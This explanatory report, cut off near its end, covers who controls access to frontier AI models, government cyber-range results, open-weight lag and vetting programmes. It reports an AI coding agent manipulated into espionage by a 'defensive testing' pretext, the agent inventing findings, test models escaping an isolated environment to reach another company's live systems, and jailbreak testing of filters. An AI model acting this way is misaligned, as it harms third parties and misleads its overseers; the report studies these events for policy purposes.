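# Who gets access to the most capable AI models: private and national control, and what it means for public bodies

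## Frontier models, who makes them and what access means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these models and decide who may use them, within limits that their home governments can tighten. Everyone else depends on those decisions, including the agencies that protect power grids, hospitals and banks in other countries. In 2026 this dependence became a practical problem. The American company Anthropic gave access to its Mythos models, which are very good at finding flaws in software, only to organisations it selected. Then in June, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide.

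### What a frontier model is

A "general-purpose" model can write text, program software and analyse data, whereas older AI products did a single job. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a model loses the label when better ones overtake it. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the word to the most advanced models "available or under development". That definition includes some models that nobody outside the developer has seen yet, which makes it harder for public bodies to prepare for them.

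These models are dual-use, meaning that they can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, people must find a flaw in a program before they can either repair it or use it to break in. A request to look for weak points reads the same whether the program belongs to the person asking or to a victim. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Anthropic's coding agent. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the attackers got the agent to cooperate by telling it that the work was defensive security testing. Because the wording of a request is poor evidence of its purpose, developers of the strongest models have started asking who is making it.

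### Closed and open-weight models

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed model, such as Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls or authorises, while with an open-weight model it publishes them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Running it therefore requires a large computing installation, but nobody's permission, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies. The drawback is that anyone with the weights can also remove the model's safeguards through further training.

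A user of a closed model never holds the model at all. A typical request goes like this:

1. The user's software sends the request over the internet, together with an access key, a string of characters that identifies the account.
2. The developer's servers check the key. Here the developer can admit the user, refuse, or cap the amount of use.
3. Filters may screen the content. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, a less capable model answers it. Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, runs with some of those safeguards lifted.
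4. The model computes its answer on the servers.
5. The answer travels back to the user, and the developer can keep a record of the whole exchange.

A developer can cut someone off with only a change at step 2, even if it doesn't own the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Buying access through an intermediary doesn't protect a customer. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in June 2026 businesses that used Anthropic's models through the major cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the model's supplier.

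The same control works poorly when access depends on nationality, because an access key identifies an account and gives little indication of the user's nationality. The US order covered only foreign persons, including those working inside the United States, but Anthropic could not identify them at short notice, so it disabled the models for all users.

### Three things a public body may need

The word "access" hides three separate needs.

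Evaluation access is permission to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Two of the main bodies that do this are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body for advanced AI, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its counterpart in the US Commerce Department. On 23 July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyber attacks. For comparison, they tested leading American closed models with the system-level safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do, to measure the models' full ability.

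Defensive access is permission to use a model to find and repair flaws in one's own systems. The United States government has used Mythos in a similar way. In June 2026, a US official said the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's consent (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

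Continuity of access is the assurance that access, once given, will not end without notice or a substitute. The clearest example of its absence came in June 2026, when government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's newest models without warning or any contractual remedy.

A body can have one of these and lack the others. An evaluator who has measured a model's skill on test networks knows how serious the risk is, but a hospital's software is no safer until someone scans and repairs it. The European Commission plans for the two jobs separately. It wants an evaluation capacity, due in 2027, to assess the models' risks, and a testing platform, due by the end of 2026, where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out models for security work. Participants will have to bring their own access keys, so a water company that no developer has given access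 will not get a closed model by joining.

European law has the same gap. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which its AI Office oversees. It can request access to a model to evaluate it, fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission cannot use these powers to make a developer supply a model to somebody who wants to defend a power station.

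Defensive access does not amount to evaluation either. A bank that scans its own code learns which flaws the model found there, but not what the model missed or how much it would help an attacker once its safeguards were off.

Continuity is the easiest of the three to overlook, because access seems settled once it starts. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which supports member states and issues security guidance, obtained Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after Anthropic had promised it. The agency did not yet have access to the newer version 5.1 (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI*, 2026). Mythos 5 had come out on 9 June, version 5.1 came out on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. At that pace, an agency that waits three months for each version will always be using one that the developer has already replaced.

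Continued access to a model is also of little use if the model isn't capable enough. Under a ten-year guarantee of access to Fable 5, many cybersecurity questions would still go to a weaker model. Running an open-weight model on its own machines gives a government the most durable access, but AISI and CAISI found the open-weight Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

### How concentrated the industry is

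The most often quoted figures on the concentration of frontier AI come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which published its *Sovereign AI Index* in April 2026. In the index's introductory text, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, CNAS says that 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the index, add that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Both figures are fair as a rough picture, but CNAS took them from other sources as background. According to its published method, the index itself covers government-backed AI projects outside those two countries.

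The computing figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the GPU cluster performance in Epoch AI's dataset and China had 15 per cent. A GPU cluster is a group of specialised chips that work together as one machine. The dataset does not cover all the computing power in the world. Epoch AI considers the distribution broadly representative but warns that reporting is uneven across companies, sectors and types of hardware. The data on China are the weakest, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds. The count is also old for this industry. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone quadrupled its computing power during 2025.

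A count by country also doesn't show who controls the computing power. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's total for AI at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were located.

The figure for models is less reliable. CNAS revised its text in August 2026 and now says "virtually all" top-ranked models, without mentioning fifty. Its source is LMArena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. These votes measure how well a model pleases people in conversation, and are a poor guide to its skill in cyber defence. A model that the public cannot try does not usually receive any votes.

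A later estimate by Epoch AI, from October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production to track where AI chips went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists 72 per cent of the computing power since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Together that is 82 per cent, against 90 in the older figure. The difference does not show that computing power is spreading, because the older count covers known clusters and the newer one covers chips. Smuggling also makes the Chinese share less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, with a wide range around it. The American share is more reliable, because two different methods both put it near three-quarters. All other countries together have between a tenth and a fifth.

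Cost explains much of this. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times each year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Companies have paid for this growth, and their share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, while the share of governments and universities shrank.

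Other governments are trying to catch up. In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (August 2026), CNAS counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and judged that every national model built from scratch lagged far behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski divide the world into producer states, in practice the United States and China, and dependent states, which rely on the producers' models to varying degrees.

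### Events from April to November 2026

Anthropic issued four versions of Mythos in these eight months, and the US order came three days after the release of the second.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it only to selected organisations, under the name Project Glasswing. |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries. |
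| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person may use either model; Anthropic disables both for everyone. |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department exempts certain trusted partners, and some US organisations begin to regain Mythos 5. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, a day after Anthropic announces the end of the US restrictions on both models. |
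| 7 July | The European Commission publishes its action plan on cybersecurity and AI. |
| 2 August | The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models take effect. |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA has access to Mythos 5; version 5.1, released on 1 September, stays closed to the agency. |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. |

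## What the strongest models can do in cyber attack and defence

The strongest closed models can break into a simulated company network without human help, including one built with no deliberate way in. They also find hundreds of real flaws in widely used software. It is less clear how they would do against a network watched by a security team, because the main public tests had no such team. Open-weight models reach the same level some months later.

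### How testers measure cyber ability

The tests closest to a real attack use simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. A range is a set of connected computers with accounts, services and weaknesses. The model gets a goal and some software tools, and has to work out the steps itself. Testers count how many steps it completes and how often it reaches the goal.

How far a model gets depends on how much computing it may use. Testers limit this by capping the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in tokens produced roughly the same amount of extra progress, and performance did not level off. A result on a range therefore applies only to the token limit used in that test, and an attacker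 who uses more tokens may get further.

Exploit benchmarks test the narrower skill of turning a known flaw into a working exploit, which is a program or input that uses the flaw to make software do what the attacker wants. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It also credits a model for reaching intermediate stages (CAISI, 2026). The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. Because the model is given the flaw, the score doesn't show whether the model could have found it.

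The best evidence of what the models can do for defenders is the number of flaws found in software that people use. Two weeks after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, Mozilla announced that it had used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. In May Anthropic said that its first fifty partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, though people have repaired only a small part of what the model found. Patching has also surged across the wider software industry. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that most servers run, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

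These counts depend on who rates the bugs. The security researcher Patrick Garrity found that Mythos rated about 90 per cent of its bugs as high severity, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to about 60 per cent. The counts also exclude any bugs the model missed.

### The British tests, from Mythos Preview to GPT-6.2 Astra

In March 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, summarised eighteen months of AI models' progress in attacking a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more attack steps than the best one eighteen months before, and that a full attempt cost about £65. No publicly available model finished the attack. The models were also "noisy", meaning defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

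Those figures were out of date within weeks. In April the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small company network of about twenty machines. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also gives results for shorter exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

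The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A model can improve a good deal without changing its name, which is a problem for a public body that relies on an old test result.

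Both ranges were easy targets. The model began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

The institute built harder ranges in response, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest, Zero Energy. It represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security controls are stronger than those of The Last Ones, and the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that it has no planted route. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, the NCSC reviewed the design, and the work took five months. AISI expected the range to remain unsolved for some time.

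Two OpenAI models solved the UK's hardest cyber test the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the network, test them, and build their own tools where existing ones failed, which was new behaviour in its ranges.

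The result has limits, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out in detail:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help.
- The range had automated controls but no security team, so the test cannot tell us whether the models would have escaped notice on a live network.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they were in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold.
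- The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That leaves fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

The third limit matters most for the headline claim, because it makes the test stronger evidence of the models' ability to take over a network once they have a foothold than of their ability to get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately. It regards this result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

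Tests on real products give more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports on FrontierCyber, the company's set of challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra, which never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, solved only 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". The scores don't fall steadily with difficulty, which suggests that how hard a challenge is for people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for the models.

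### How fast the ability is growing

AISI measures the pace of progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. AISI uses a set of short cyber exercises, with measured expert times for over a third of them and expert estimates for the rest. The time horizon of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. To keep models comparable over the years, AISI allows each only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges, so the absolute lengths understate what the models can do.

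In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Doubling every 8 months multiplies the time horizon by almost three in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by almost six.

The AI Security Institute's latest published estimate, from May 2026, keeps the figure of 4.7 months but adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both far exceeded the trend. The institute could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because it had run out of hard enough tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set cannot be used to measure how long a task it could manage.

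Two other groups have found similar rates. The research organisation METR uses the same method for software engineering, and its results imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested offensive cyber skills with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus reports task lengths at a 50 per cent success rate, an easier standard than AISI's 80 per cent, so they look longer than AISI's for similar models.

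A doubling time of four to six months therefore fairly describes the period up to early 2026. There is no such figure for the months since, but AISI has raised its forecasts several times this year and sees no sign of a slowdown, as Thesis9 notes.

### The dispute over Anthropic's first claims

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said the model had found vulnerabilities in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Critics objected that the evidence came from the company selling the model, and that the company's technical report was less impressive than the announcement.

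The sharpest criticism concerned a test on Firefox. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution in 72.4 per cent of attempts. The model was exploiting flaws that an older model, Opus 4.6, had already found, and the target was a copy of part of the browser's environment with some of its protections missing. Anthropic also acknowledged that "almost every successful run relies on the same two now-patched bugs". Without those two bugs, the success rate fell below 5 per cent.

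The critics were right that the 72.4 per cent rate gives an exaggerated impression of how many flaws the model could exploit. It could exploit two of them very reliably and the others hardly ever, so repairing those two would have stopped nearly all of the successful attacks. But the rate measured the model's ability to build exploits, and it is no evidence against the claim that the model could find flaws. Mozilla's 271 repairs are much better evidence on that question, because Mozilla makes the software and had to accept each flaw as real before repairing it.

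Later tests also showed that the best models, at least as a group, can exploit a broad range of flaws. ExploitBench has 41 separate flaws, so two easy ones can't produce a high score. CAISI reports that by July the most capable closed models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra then reached a perfect score on the benchmark in September.

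A second group of critics tried to show that Mythos Preview was not special. They took a flaw that Anthropic had presented as one of the model's main discoveries and gave the relevant code to eight open models. All eight identified the flaw, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. If cheap models that anyone can download can identify the same flaw, it is hard to see why Anthropic should withhold Mythos from the public.

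Recognising a flaw in selected code is easier than finding it in a large code base, however, because whoever selected the code has already done the search. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and the flaw may depend on how distant parts of it interact. A model searching that much code may also raise many false alarms. Suppose that a program has 10,000 functions, that one contains a serious flaw, and that a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. Even if the model recognises the real flaw, a person will have to check about 500 false reports as well. A test that shows the model only the faulty passage can't reveal this problem, because a model that called everything faulty would get full marks.

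The result still matters, because a small model is cheap enough to run over every function in a program, and a second program can discard many of the false alarms by trying to trigger each suspected flaw. A patient attacker with some engineering skill could get part of the way to Mythos Preview's abilities like this. The test shows that the knowledge needed to recognise such a flaw was already widespread in April, but not that the open models could search for flaws on their own or turn them into working attacks. Three months later, the Kimi K3 assessment found a wide gap in the ability to turn flaws into working attacks.

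### Use in real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign from that September. It was the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyber attack at scale outside a laboratory. Anthropic estimated that its coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The agent surveyed the targets, found and exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. The human operators stepped in at only a few decision points.

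The attackers got into only a small number of their targets. Their tools were mostly open source and unsophisticated, and independent analysts thought that only the volume of work and the way the attackers had organised it were new. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the agent also exaggerated its findings and invented some, so the operators had to check its work by hand. Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used and which could see its own records but not the rest of the operation. The case is good evidence that a state-sponsored group found an AI agent worth using, but weak evidence that the agent let the group do something it could not have done otherwise.

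An accident in July 2026 is in some ways stronger evidence of ability, because the target was a real business that no tester had simplified. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski treat the episode mainly as a failure of containment, since OpenAI had removed safeguards and had not sealed the environment. That is a sensible view of who was responsible, but the models still had to be capable enough to reach those systems.

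Criminal use has grown since. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, across several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as explaining that attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. They exploit only familiar weaknesses. The tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but they do change the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks.

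Earlier the same month, the NCSC had warned that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if attackers are using AI mainly to exploit old, unpatched weaknesses faster. For now, then, an organisation that installs updates promptly and controls its passwords is protected against most of what attackers do with AI. The results on Zero Energy, a network that followed many standard defensive practices, give reason to doubt that this protection will last.

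### How far behind open-weight models are

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI in July 2026 found that it trailed the best closed models most in exploit development. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's overall score, which includes the intermediate stages, was 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks.

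The gap was narrower on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its result was close to that of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier and reached step 16.

CAISI calls these results preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their tests. Its overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wide. The closed models were tested without their system-level safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

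The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap in months by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight model performs most like and counting the time between the two releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table adds a later comparison from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026).

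| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short exercises | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short exercises | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Simulated networks | 4 months, or 5 to the publication of the weights |

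The December result matters most, because in July nobody knew whether open-weight models could match the large jump that closed models had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so within months. AISI used three new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes one of them, Doing Life, as a small company network with live antivirus software on every machine and the weaker login methods switched off. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but did not finish. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

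Ten attempts each is too few for a difference of one success to be meaningful, so the results support no claim stronger than "comparable". The new ranges also test only one kind of skill, working through a network. Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits, and these results don't show whether its successor has caught up in that skill.

The gap may be smaller than these figures, or may not exist, for someone without special permission. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but ran the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's vetting and filters keep ordinary customers from using the abilities that AISI measured in Mythos 5. The best tool available to an attacker who can't get around those controls may already be an open-weight model.

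The best current estimate is that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by four to seven months, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) judged in December that this had broadly held. The estimate covers models that AISI has already been able to match. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved Zero Energy, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did not. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model with abilities similar to GPT-6 Astra's will appear between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

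## How a developer chooses who may use a restricted model

Anthropic changed how it chooses Mythos users twice in 2026. In April it picked about fifty organisations itself. In June it released a filtered version of the next model to everyone and kept a less filtered version for its partners. Since October, security teams and individual researchers have been able to apply for access. OpenAI has vetted applicants since early 2026. Both companies write the conditions, decide most cases alone and can end access.

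### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Selected organisations would first use it to repair important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners besides Anthropic, all headquartered in the United States. Seven are large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are security firms, JPMorganChase is a bank, and the Linux Foundation is a non-profit that supports open-source software.

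More than forty other organisations received the model. Anthropic did not name them and said only that they build or maintain critical software infrastructure, so outsiders cannot count them by country.

The named list includes no power, water or telecommunications company, no hospital and no public body. Even within the US government, responsibility for civilian infrastructure did not bring early access. Anthropic was discussing the model with US officials, but in April the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American infrastructure, still had no access, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). The Pentagon had access by May, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*.

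Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to search source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure the devices on their networks, and test their own systems by attacking them. It also asked them to share information and good practice with each other as far as they could, and promised to publish a report within 90 days.

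Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, so cost was not much of an obstacle at first. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million tokens it wrote.

The confidentiality terms caused more trouble. The US congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that a non-disclosure agreement stopped partners from telling other organisations about critical flaws. His letter appears in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, a release from his office. Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, and that it had written confidentiality protections into the contracts at partners' request. In mid-May it began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings,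 tools and code as they saw fit, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). By then the clauses had been in force for about five weeks of a programme meant to give defenders a head start.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water, health care, communications and hardware well, and said the new group covered them. It chose organisations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Anthropic had also discussed the expansion with the US government for several weeks. The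 announcement does not name the new organisations or their countries.

### One model with two sets of filters

A week later, Anthropic found a way to sell the same abilities to the public while limiting who gets the dangerous ones. Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 in its filters, called classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. They cover three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. Flagged requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice.

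Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That average is a poor guide for security teams, whose work falls in the filtered area. According to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product for research, gave the example of a student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software. Opus 4.8 would answer that student. Penn also acknowledged that the cautious settings would catch some legitimate security work.

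Anthropic lifted the filters on Mythos 5 for approved users, but only in the field it had approved them for. Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber filters. For selected biology researchers, the company planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters.

The arrangement works only if users cannot get around the filters. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside participants in a reward scheme found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first session. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent such tricks completely, and it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch an attacker early.

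To do that, the company introduced a rule to keep everything sent to or from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud platforms. It promises not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after that period in almost all cases. A public body might still hesitate to use these models, because a request to find weak points in a hospital network is itself sensitive.

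In August Anthropic also began letting business customers use Mythos 5 without direct access, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Partner companies would similarly build the model into their own security tools. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from a user who can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a finished patch can't ask it for an exploit. This arrangement suits a small utility with no security researchers, but not a team that needs to test whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, because that work requires steering the model.

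### Who can use Mythos now

The current version, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the April price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can use it through separate verification programmes. Security teams apply to the three-tier Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded on 6 October.

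| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks |
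| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, everyone else has to supply evidence. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, describes its security work, and confirms that it has certain protections, such as a second login step besides the password. The two higher tiers also require background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

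Red Team Access has separate requirements for government testing teams. A team must give its name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide professional certificates, public evidence of its work or a redacted test report.

Approval covers only the applicant's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Mythos for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and for now its clients may not instruct the model directly. Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference.

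Access for ordinary defensive work is much easier to get than it was in April. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply for a stronger model than the one Anthropic first gave to about fifty organisations, and may have an answer in two days. Anthropic still tightly restricts the top tier, and reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government". A European grid operator that wants to run the riskiest tests on its own control systems therefore needs a decision involving a foreign government. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators, and that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify anyone for the top tier.

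An earlier October edition of the *Cyber Verification Program* page also lists factors that might lead Anthropic to refuse an applicant: the nature of the work, whether Anthropic can verify the applicant, the legal environment, and the risk that somebody could divert the access or compel the organisation to hand it over. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This could affect some public cyber defenders, because a few national cyber agencies belong to an intelligence service. The British NCSC, for example, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

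### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI decided earlier to take applications on a large scale. In April, when Anthropic's model was available to roughly forty organisations beyond the launch partners, OpenAI added new tiers to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that users who passed stricter checks got a more permissive model. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

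An individual who wants Daybreak Blue goes through these steps, according to OpenAI:

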